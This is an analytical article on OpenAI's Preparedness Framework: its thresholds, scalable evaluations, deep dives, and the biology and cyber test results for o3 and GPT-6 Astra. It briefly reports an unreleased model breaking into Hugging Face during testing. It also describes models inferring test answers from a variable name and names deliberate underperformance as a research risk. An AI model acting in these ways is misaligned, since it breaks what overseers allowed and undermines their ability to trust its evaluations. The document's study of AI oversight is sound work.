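# Scalable evaluations and expert deep dives in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

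## What is the Preparedness Framework, and why does it test models in two ways?

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for testing its AI models for dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards those models need. OpenAI published it in December 2023 as a "beta" and issued version 2 on 15 April 2025. Other developers have written similar policies, and footnotes in version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), cite those of Anthropic and Meta as parallels or influences.

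The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm. By OpenAI's definition, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI deliberately set this threshold high and handles lesser harms elsewhere in its safety work. In 2025 it removed persuasion, a category in the beta version, because it judged that the risks of persuasion did not fit the criteria.

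### Categories and thresholds

Version 2 has three Tracked Categories, the areas of ability that OpenAI measures for every deployment the policy covers: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, an area must pose a risk that meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and it must either happen immediately or have no feasible remedy. Finally, the risk must be measurable with tests that closely track the potential for harm. Areas that don't meet all five criteria, such as a model's ability to replicate itself or to underperform deliberately in tests, go on a separate list of Research Categories, for which OpenAI commits to developing better threat models and tests.

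Each Tracked Category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a Critical model creates a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. Shortened versions of OpenAI's threshold descriptions appear below.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, so that they can create a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with tools and equipment attached, completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
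| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | The model finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal alone |
| AI self-improvement | The model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | The model fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months |

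The High and Critical levels differ in when safeguards must be in place. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk, and it must keep the model under suitable security controls during development. At Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. Version 2 did not contain a Critical standard for safeguards, so under its table of thresholds, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified one.

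The requirements at High differ by category. A model at High in biology needs safeguards against misuse before external release. In cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model acting against its operators' intentions, and these apply to large-scale use inside the company. For self-improvement, the only listed requirement at High is security. A wrong finding therefore has more serious consequences in some categories than in others, and a model that reaches Critical unnoticed would continue training without the protections required at that level.

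### Who decides

OpenAI compiles the test results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across the company. The SAG reviews the report, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can review decisions and require reports. The board itself can reverse a decision.

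The SAG has less independence than its name might suggest. Leadership appoints its members and chair, members serve one-year terms, and leadership can decide without the group, which in OpenAI's wording cannot "filibuster". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for leadership to consult the board about SAG appointments and for the board to receive appropriate documentation without having to ask. Version 2 has neither provision. Outside management, only the board can overturn a release decision, which otherwise stands.

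The beta version of the framework assigned a dedicated Preparedness team to design, run and report on the evaluations. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says that the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web.

### Testing under the 2023 beta

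Under the beta version of the framework, OpenAI graded each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. A running Scorecard was to show two grades per category, one from before OpenAI added safeguards and one from after. OpenAI could release only models graded medium or below after safeguards, and could further develop only models graded high or below. The beta did not divide tests into quick and deep ones.

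OpenAI wanted the grade before safeguards to reflect the "worst known case". It planned to test base models with prompts written to get their best performance, and also versions trained further for a particular kind of misuse, with no protections in place. The reasoning is that a malicious user will work to draw out what a model can do, so testing with less effort understates the danger.

The beta was more specific than version 2 would be about how often to test. OpenAI was to run evaluations "continually" before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. A major algorithmic breakthrough or a more than twofold increase in "effective compute" called for a new round. Effective compute usually means the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for more efficient algorithms, but OpenAI neither defined it in the beta nor gave a baseline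 for the doubling. If the baseline is the last evaluation, a model whose effective compute grew tenfold during training would go through about three extra rounds before the release decision. The Preparedness team was also to send a monthly report to the SAG, the leadership and the board, who could adjust that schedule.

It is less clear which tests OpenAI would have run at each of those rounds. The beta included a mock Scorecard, with placeholders for results, and the tests on it differ greatly in how much time and work they take. One is a set of multiple-choice questions about hacking, which a computer can mark in minutes. Another has biologists with doctorates write instructions for developing a biological agent, and compares those who use only a search engine with those who also use a GPT model. A parallel version uses undergraduates. There is also a hacking contest in which human participants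 work with ChatGPT. Studies with people need recruitment, supervision and expert grading, and it is hard to see how OpenAI could have repeated them at every doubling of compute. The beta set one schedule for all the tests and had no rule about which could be skipped when time was short.

### Why OpenAI split the tests in 2025

OpenAI attributes the change to the pace of releases. By early 2025 it had begun to build "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and it found that this approach could produce new abilities with less training than before. Better models could therefore come out more often. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, OpenAI adds that it can sometimes improve a model without a major new training run, and concludes that evaluations "must be able to scale, too".

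Version 2 accordingly has two forms of test:

- Scalable evaluations are automated tests that measure proxies for a capability threshold, each with a score, fixed in advance, that signals that a model may have reached it.
- Deep dives are further evidence-gathering, such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous behaviour) or laboratory studies, that checks what the scalable evaluations found.

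Every covered model goes through the scalable evaluations before deployment. A deep dive follows if the SAG wants more evidence.

OpenAI's April 2025 announcement and version 2 of the framework describe slightly different purposes for deep dives. In the announcement, experts carry them out to ensure that the automated tests "are measuring the right things", so one good study could serve several models in a row. The framework defines them as providing evidence on whether a particular model has crossed a capability threshold, so they have to be repeated when the model changes. OpenAI does not separate these two purposes or set a timetable for deep dives. The introduction to version 2 calls them "periodic", but the operative passages leave them to the SAG's discretion.

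Version 2 also removed the compute trigger and tied the mandatory tests to deployment. OpenAI says that it still evaluates models during development, and it will apply the policy to a development checkpoint if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release, but growth in compute alone does not oblige it to test again. The change log lists twelve key changes but omits this one. A release-based rule can miss a model that becomes dangerous while it is still in the laboratory. It may still catch more than a compute trigger if models can gain important abilities with little extra training, because a doubling of training compute would then be a poor signal of when to test, but OpenAI does not make that argument.

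There was also a less flattering explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the new version came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, described by the outlet as OpenAI's chief of preparedness, said that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Both explanations could be true. Automated tests let a company check more models than human experts could, but they also let it release a model sooner on evidence that no expert has examined. Which of these happens depends on how often the company conducts deep dives, and version 2 doesn't set a minimum frequency.

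### The texts in force

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, chiefly under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It does not replace version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. In its 28 May announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

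The legal document sets a much lower bar for harm. It counts a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. Its four risk categories are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sorts capabilities into numbered tiers. For cyber offence and biological threats, Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the wording of High and Critical.

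The two-stage testing carries over almost word for word. Before deployment, models undergo "a suite of scalable evaluations" that measure proxies against scores set in advance, and OpenAI then uses expert red-teaming, consultations and resource-intensive third-party studies to validate the findings. The passage does not use the term "deep dive". It adds a caution, missing from the definitions in version 2, that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not show that it has. OpenAI treats manipulation differently because it thinks monitoring after release may suit many of those risks better than testing beforehand.

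On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports two causes: OpenAI had concluded that Astra, its next model, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during testing. OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. The break-in happened before release, when version 2 of the framework requires the fewest tests.

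Constantin says most of the framework dates to December 2023 and no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building. That is fair for some of the thresholds. The Critical definition for cybersecurity, for example, is nearly the same in both versions, except that the beta refers to flaws across "all software projects" and version 2 refers to many hardened critical systems. The two-tier testing is newer, and none of the reported reasons for the rewrite is a complaint about it.

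OpenAI kept applying the old text in the meantime. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra as its first Critical model, in cybersecurity. That post's link to the framework leads to the April 2025 announcement, so it seems that OpenAI had not yet made the update.

No successor was known by the end of November 2026, so version 2, with both its tiers, appears to be still in force in December. OpenAI's publications since August give some idea of where the rewrite might go. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward), and says that OpenAI is "working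 on a framework to codify these practices". It is unclear whether that means the new Preparedness Framework or a separate document. Either way, such a rule would restore a compulsory check during training, which the beta had.

In November OpenAI began a pilot in which assessors from four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Like the deep dives in version 2 of the framework, this is slow, expert work, but the deep dives are meant to determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, which is not the pilot's stated subject. On 30 November OpenAI also proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports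 that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and that OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one common yardstick. The article mentions no change to the Preparedness Framework.

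## How do automated tests become a finding about a threshold?

Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decides whether a model needs testing, runs automated tests on it, and passes the scores to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for a finding. Computers grade the tests, but nearly everything else depends on human judgment, including what score should count as a warning.

### Which deployments need testing

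The policy applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless OpenAI already has a Safeguards Report that deals with the risks at that threshold. (A Safeguards Report is an internal document that sets out the protections for a deployment and the evidence that they work.) OpenAI gives four examples of covered deployments:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally, such as o1 or o3
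- any agentic system, meaning one that takes actions by itself, that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only OpenAI staff use
- any significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply
- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

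The rule for updates is circular, because an update needs testing if the model's capability has risen unexpectedly, but OpenAI can't know about the rise until someone tests the update. Suppose that engineers retrain a released model to write better code, and the model also gets better at diagnosing failed laboratory experiments. Nobody expected the second change, so nobody has a reason to run the biology tests, and the change may go unnoticed.

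According to a footnote, if OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model it has already found to be below High, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. The SAG decides ambiguous cases once someone has identified them as ambiguous.

This default saves work, because many updates change a model's tone or speed and leave its dangerous capabilities where they were. OpenAI could still escape the circle by running its automated tests on every update, and it has sometimes tested more than the policy demands. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models released in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) reports that it ran scalable evaluations throughout training, on intermediate versions, and again on the candidates for launch. (A system card is the public document, issued with a model, that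 reports its safety testing.)

The Frontier Governance Framework comes closer to a rule for updates, but it says only that OpenAI "may from time to time" run "light touch evaluations" at certain trigger points, which may include the release of an updated model. It does not name the tests.

OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes another check. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. This helps with new models, but it's unclear whether the review would apply to an update to a model already on sale, since the update does not obviously change the model's stage.

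The exception for existing Safeguards Reports also changes the purpose of the tests. Once OpenAI has safeguards for a High model in biology, a second High model that the same safeguards protect raises no new issue under the policy. The tests then matter for determining whether the model has reached Critical, or High in another category.

### Drawing out what the model can do

As under the beta, OpenAI tests for what an attacker could get out of the system, an effort it calls "elicitation". Version 2's main rules are to test the model at its most capable settings, to use a variant that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may have to be trained separately, and to give the model the best available scaffolds, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. The effort should also match the access attackers will have. If OpenAI releases a model's weights, the numbers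 that make up the trained model, attackers can train it further, so testers should too.

A model that refuses a question gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer, so refusals can hide what a model knows. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI therefore trained "helpful-only" variants, which answer even unsafe requests. On one set of questions about biological threats, the versions intended for launch refused every question about operational planning, while the helpful-only variants answered enough correctly for OpenAI to conclude that the test was nearly too easy.

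OpenAI regards the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later get more out of the same model with better prompts or scaffolds. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account, and in the Frontier Governance Framework it adds that it applies "appropriate safety margins". Neither document specifies how large the allowance should be, so two careful reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same score.

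### From a proxy to a warning score

OpenAI measures proxies because no automated test can show directly whether a novice could make a biological weapon with a model's help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents the hypothesis that laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through lab work and rarely write down. OpenAI therefore tests whether the model can work out why experiments went wrong.

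OpenAI sets a warning score for each scalable evaluation, which it calls an "indicative threshold". In version 2 of the framework, it says it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall". High precision means that most models that reach the warning score have crossed the capability threshold. High recall means that most models that have crossed the capability threshold reach the warning score. OpenAI gives no figure for either, and it is hard to see how it could calculate one, because it would need many models already known by other means to be above or below the capability threshold.

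*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, describes the scalable evaluations as cheap. They are cheap to run, but building them can take a lot of expert work. For one biology test, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used, modified those that came from publications, and wrote three troubleshooting questions about each. Other experts reviewed the questions. OpenAI then had 12 scientists take the test to set a reference score.

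OpenAI notes in the Frontier Governance Framework that tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold but can't prove that it has. This makes sense if a test measures an ability that is necessary but not sufficient for crossing the threshold. For example, if a novice needs expert-level troubleshooting advice to make a weapon, a model that is bad at troubleshooting can't give them the help they need. A model that is good at it removes that obstacle, but the novice still has to obtain the materials, do the physical work and follow the advice correctly.

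The lower-bound rule makes it harder to rule out a threshold crossing than it first seems. Let *m* be the indicative threshold, *S* the measured score, and *A* the best score that anyone could get out of the model. Assume that every model over the capability threshold has *A* ≥ *m*, so a model with *A* < *m* is below it. Testers observe only *S*, which is at most *A* if we set aside luck and leaked answers. A score below *m* therefore rules out a crossing only if the elicitation gap, *A* − *S*, is smaller than the distance to the indicative threshold, *m* − *S*. This makes the evidence of safety weak when the score is just below *m* and good when it is far below.

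OpenAI has responded to this uncertainty by treating some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. With this precautionary designation, OpenAI can protect against a model without first proving that it is dangerous. Astra's Critical designation in cybersecurity began this way in August 2026, when OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that level.

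### The SAG's three options

Besides the scores, the Capabilities Report contains anything noteworthy that should affect how the SAG interprets them. According to OpenAI, the SAG's next steps can include any of these:

- It can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, and recommend that OpenAI put the corresponding safeguards in place and assess them.
- It can find that the model has not crossed one. If the scalable evaluations stayed below their indicative thresholds, the SAG may reach this finding and recommend no further action.
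- It can recommend a deep dive if it needs more evidence before it makes a recommendation.

Under version 2, the SAG's finding on whether a model has crossed a threshold is a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, including how sound the tests are. Version 2 requires no particular response when a score is above its mark, so the SAG does not have to find that the model has crossed the threshold or order a deep dive. Version 2 also does not specify how many tests have to reach their marks before the SAG should be concerned.

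This flexibility has a good reason: tests go out of date and sometimes contain mistakes, and a strict rule would bind OpenAI to a result even when it knew the result was wrong. But fixing a mark in advance is meant to stop a company from explaining away an inconvenient score, and a holistic judgment lets it do that. Outsiders can tell a justified departure from an excuse only if OpenAI publishes the marks, the scores and its reasons for departing from the marks.

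OpenAI has committed to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even if the SAG has not yet made a formal finding. This makes a delayed finding less dangerous, because the safeguards may be partly ready when it comes.

### The biology tests for o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, the first models to go through the new process, on 16 April 2025, a day after it issued version 2 of the framework. It used four biology tests, which also served as indicators for the chemical half of the category because OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe.

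| Test | Task | Human baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Give detailed answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat | None given | Helpful-only versions of both models scored above 20% in every stage |
| Multimodal virology troubleshooting | Choose the right answer to 350 questions about virology experiments | 40% (average) | Both models scored above the baseline |
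| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Explain in a short answer how to fix 108 procedures that contain serious errors | 54% (consensus); 42% (median) | Every version scored below 54%; only the helpful-only o3 with web browsing beat 42% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions that are obscure to anyone without hands-on experience | 80% (consensus); 63% (80th percentile) | Every version scored below 80%, but both models beat 63% |

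OpenAI wrote the long-form questions and detailed marking guides with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. Another AI model, a version of o1-preview without safety measures, graded the answers. OpenAI compared its grades with those of a biosecurity expert and adjusted the guides. The ProtocolQA baselines came from 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience.

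The SAG found that neither model had reached High. OpenAI reports this finding and the test results, but does not explain how the group used the results to reach it, and gives no indicative thresholds for these tests. Readers can reconstruct part of the reasoning from the human baselines.

The virology result can't have been decisive. GPT-4o, a much older model, had also beaten the 40% average, and OpenAI had just written in version 2 that none of its models was yet capable enough to pose severe risks. The long-form test had no human baseline. That leaves ProtocolQA and the tacit knowledge test, where the models fell short of the experts' consensus. On the tacit knowledge test, both models would have exceeded the mark if OpenAI had instead set it at 63%, the 80th percentile score for experts with doctorates.

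OpenAI's own summary depends on the difference between experts and novices. OpenAI concluded that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but it considered this risk limited because such people already have most of the knowledge they need. The High threshold concerns help to novices. OpenAI wrote that several of its tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, and that it expected a model to cross the threshold in the near future.

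High capability is hard to rule out for a model "on the cusp", particularly when its scores are lower bounds. o3 would have been a natural candidate for High under the precautionary approach that OpenAI later described in the Frontier Governance Framework. In April 2025, OpenAI instead increased its investment in safeguards and began to develop harder tests. Because OpenAI did not find that o3 had reached High, the framework did not require a Safeguards Report, although OpenAI says it deployed significant protections anyway.

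### The marks for GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, OpenAI was publishing the indicative thresholds for its biology tests. Astra's system card covers three of the four tests from 2025, leaving out the long-form questions, and adds TroubleshootingBench, the test that uses the scientists' own procedures.

The scores below include a correction for refusals. Version 2 of the framework calls for testing a model variant that almost never refuses, but for the High tests OpenAI used one that refused quite often. It therefore calculated a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

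| Test for High | Questions | Indicative threshold | Source of the mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | Experts' consensus | 63.33% | 90.00% |
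| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The virology mark is lower than the 2025 baseline because the test has become harder. The model must now pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten, with no partial credit, and the average expert scores 22.1%. The ProtocolQA mark is still 54%, which OpenAI called the consensus of experts in 2025 and the 80th percentile in 2026. Both descriptions could be true, but they are different standards, and OpenAI doesn't explain the change.

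The result of the tacit knowledge test depends on how refusals are counted. Astra's two scores are equivalent to 38 and 54 correct answers out of 60, so the correction added 16 answers that the model never gave. Counting them all as correct is deliberately generous. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, used a more moderate method in its own tests of Astra and left refused questions out. Here that would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the mark, though Astra might have fallen below it on the full test if the refused questions were much harder than the rest.

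After the correction, three of the four scores are above their marks. OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High, as a precaution, and added that laboratory studies with people might eventually change that conclusion. This is an example of the asymmetry, because even clear scores on most of the tests justified only a precautionary designation.

The finding also depends partly on two tests that OpenAI is considering retiring, the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI thinks both may be saturated, meaning so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models. Without them, one of the two remaining tests would be above its mark and the other below, and version 2 has no rule for a tie.

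ProtocolQA is the exception among these tests, because Astra's corrected score of 45.37% is barely above the 42% that one version of o3 had already exceeded in April 2025. Astra is a far more capable model in general, and refusals can't explain its low score because the correction accounts for them. The setup may have changed between the two cards, or the test may have a flaw that lowers every model's score. If it has such a flaw, a low score is only weak evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested.

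For the Critical threshold, OpenAI uses tests of biological design in which the model has to predict laboratory results, most of them unpublished. Where OpenAI tested both the ordinary and the helpful-only version of a model, the table shows the better score.

| Test for Critical | What the model predicts | Preliminary threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | How efficiently variants of a viral vector's shell package | 0.600 | 0.528 |
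| SHP2 protein function | How small changes affect a well-studied human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 cell entry | How well existing viral proteins work with cell receptors from different mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Which mutations will appear in a virus that infects bacteria, and in the DNA it evolves alongside | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

Astra did not reach any of the four marks, so OpenAI found that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. On the SHP2 test, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35, so removing refusals does not always produce the strongest model.

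The marks for Critical have a weaker basis than those for High. OpenAI could set the High marks by giving the same questions to scientists, but for Critical it relied mainly on expert opinion about what score would be worrying. It based the marks for the three newest tests on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for the phage test it also used a statistical baseline. OpenAI says the marks for these three tests were difficult to set, and it expects to revise them.

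### Which marks are public

Version 2 contains no numerical indicative thresholds. It commits OpenAI to publishing the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each Tracked Category and its reasons for deploying a model, with redactions where necessary. That commitment doesn't mention the indicative thresholds, so whether outsiders can compare a score with its threshold depends on what OpenAI includes in each system card.

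To test o3's cybersecurity skills, OpenAI gave it more than 100 hacking puzzles known as capture-the-flag challenges. It solved 59% of the professional-level ones when it had 12 attempts at each. OpenAI says that it compared the results with "the thresholds established by the Preparedness Framework" and that o3 didn't succeed sufficiently at the professional level. But the framework describes its cybersecurity thresholds only in words, so a reader can't tell whether o3 would have needed to solve 60% or 95% of those challenges to reach one.

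Astra's card is much better on biology, where it gives an indicative threshold for every current test and for two that OpenAI is retiring. But it gives no threshold for ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and on which Astra scored 100%.

A mark guards against wishful thinking only if OpenAI set it before seeing the score. The marks for the three new Critical tests appeared in the same document as Astra's results, so outsiders have to trust that the marks came first. OpenAI could remove this doubt by publishing the marks for its next model before testing the model.

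### When a score is too close to call

Even with a public mark, a single percentage can give a false sense of precision, because any test contains only a sample of the questions that OpenAI could have asked. Take Astra's corrected score on ProtocolQA, 45.37%, which is 49 out of 108. If we treat the questions as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, with one answer to each, the standard error is

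√(0.4537 × 0.5463 / 108) ≈ 0.048

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 36% to 55%. Astra scored more than eight points below the indicative threshold of 54%, but the result is still just compatible with a model that would reach the threshold on a larger set of questions.

The true interval may be slightly narrower. Astra's uncorrected score of 41.36% does not correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 108, which suggests that OpenAI averaged several attempts at each question. Averaging removes some of the randomness, perhaps enough to bring the top of the interval below 54%.

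OpenAI's own intervals can be too narrow for a different reason. According to the o3 card, OpenAI calculates them by repeatedly resampling the model's attempts at each problem. This measures how much the score would vary if the same model took the same test again, but leaves out most of the uncertainty about how it would do on different questions. If a model always got the same 49 questions right and the same 59 wrong, resampling would give 45.37% every time and an interval of zero width, even though its performance on other questions would still be uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that the method can understate uncertainty, especially with small sets of problems.

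The marks are uncertain too. The 80th percentile score among 12 scientists depends on the two or three best performers, so a different group of 12 could easily have produced a different mark for TroubleshootingBench.

If a test is meant to rule out a dangerous capability, the cautious approach is to compare the mark with the top of the interval instead of the score itself. On a 108-question test with a mark of 54%, a model would then have to score below about 45% for the test to rule out the capability. Version 2 has no such rule and leaves this to the SAG's judgment. The lack of a rule made no difference for Astra, because the other three tests had already indicated High, but it could have mattered for o3. The strongest version of o3 scored somewhere between 42% and 54% on ProtocolQA, one of only two tests on which it fell short of the experts' consensus. Much of that range is too close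 to the mark to rule out the capability.

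## What does a deep dive consist of, and what can it establish?

When the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is unsure from automated scores whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it can ask for a deep dive. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, this may include red-teaming by experts, consultations with experts, resource-intensive third-party evaluations (such as laboratory studies in biology or assessments by independent evaluators), and "any other activity requested by SAG". OpenAI sets no minimum size, cost or duration for any of these, so a deep dive could range from a conversation with one virologist to a year of laboratory trials.

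The wording of a threshold partly determines what a deep dive can establish. The Critical threshold in cybersecurity describes what a model can do by itself, so even one verified attack on a real target is strong evidence. The High threshold in biology describes how much a model helps a novice, compared with the tools of 2021. A single success can't show how much the model helped, because the novice might have succeeded anyway. Testers have to compare people who have the model with people who don't, with enough participants to tell a real difference from luck.

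### Expert red-teaming

The designer of an automated test must decide beforehand what counts as success. A specialist who works directly with the model can set a problem that nobody has solved, follow up on a partly successful attempt, and judge whether the result would work in practice.

That judgment can change what a good score means. SecureBio, the nonprofit that tested Astra's biology capabilities, checked whether the model could get around screening software meant to catch orders for dangerous DNA. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that one response was the first SecureBio had seen earn full credit on both of the test's criteria. SecureBio's experts then reviewed it and found possible problems with its efficiency and reliability, so it is uncertain whether the method would be practical.

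Red-teamers need a version of the model that rarely refuses, enough computing power for long attempts, and an isolated environment where a successful attack can do no harm. Their skill can also make the model seem more or less capable than it is. A biologist with little practice using AI models may get poor answers where an experienced user would get good ones, and the SAG would then underestimate the danger. A skilled hacker may steer the model away from so many dead ends that nobody can tell whether the hacker or the model found the flaw.

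OpenAI avoided the steering problem with Astra by forbidding its experts to give the model any ideas. That was the right test for the Critical threshold, which requires a model to work "without human intervention". The test reveals less about what a skilled attacker could do with the model's help. OpenAI notes that a person directs the model in most AI-assisted research into software flaws.

### Expert consultation and other requests

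Experts can also help without testing the model. They can answer questions that come before any test, such as which step in making a weapon is hardest and what kind of help would get someone past it. To prepare for the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, who helped it define five bottlenecks to monitor: creative ideation, novel design, wet-lab assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation.

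All four automated tests that OpenAI now uses for Critical in biology concern novel design. Its tests for High cover laboratory troubleshooting, but Astra's system card has no dedicated test with an indicative threshold for creative ideation, operational assistance or laboratory automation. OpenAI can use a list like this to find what it isn't measuring, which it couldn't learn from scores on its existing tests.

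Consultation is quick and fairly cheap, but it collects opinions, and the people who give them may not know the model. The SAG can ask independent experts what they think of its evidence, and OpenAI notes in version 2 that such people "may not necessarily be AI experts". A virologist can judge whether a model's advice is correct, but may not realise that the model would do better with different prompts or tools. Experts can also overestimate a model. Active Site, which ran a randomised laboratory trial, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that many experts had predicted AI would help novices more than it did.

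Expert advice on a test's score thresholds also doesn't establish that the test is sound. OpenAI surveyed 20 experts when it set the thresholds for two earlier Critical tests in biology, and it has since retired both. In one test, the model had to pick out the proteins that really bind to a target, without being told that each set of five contained exactly one. OpenAI later found in the transcripts that some versions of the model had inferred this from the name of a software variable, which included the words "single_true". The other test graded DNA designs against the predictions of another AI model, so a high score might only have meant that the model being tested had learned to reproduce the other model's mistakes.

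The SAG could, for example, request a reading of transcripts under the last item on OpenAI's list. This needs no laboratory or outside partner, and it can show whether a model's score came from the ability the test was meant to measure. OpenAI does not say whether the SAG asked for it in this case.

### Laboratory studies with novices

A laboratory study is the most direct way to find out whether a model helps people do hands-on work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small one at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five to use the internet without AI.

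Everyone had the same task, which took about three days. They had to insert DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, get the bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, and prepare a sample so that a machine could confirm the result. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. The groups' results diverged on the second day, when participants had to grow the altered bacteria and switch on production. Three of the five people with ChatGPT managed this, compared with one of the four remaining in the other group.

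The result is in the direction one would expect if the model helped, but it is very weak evidence. Suppose that the model made no difference and that the same four people would have succeeded in either group. The chance that a random split puts at least three of those four in the same group is

1 − C(5,2)² / C(10,4) = 1 − 100/210 ≈ 0.52

So luck alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about half the time. If the true rates were 20% and 60%, the usual formula gives a little over 20 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If they were 20% and 40%, a study would need about 80 per group.

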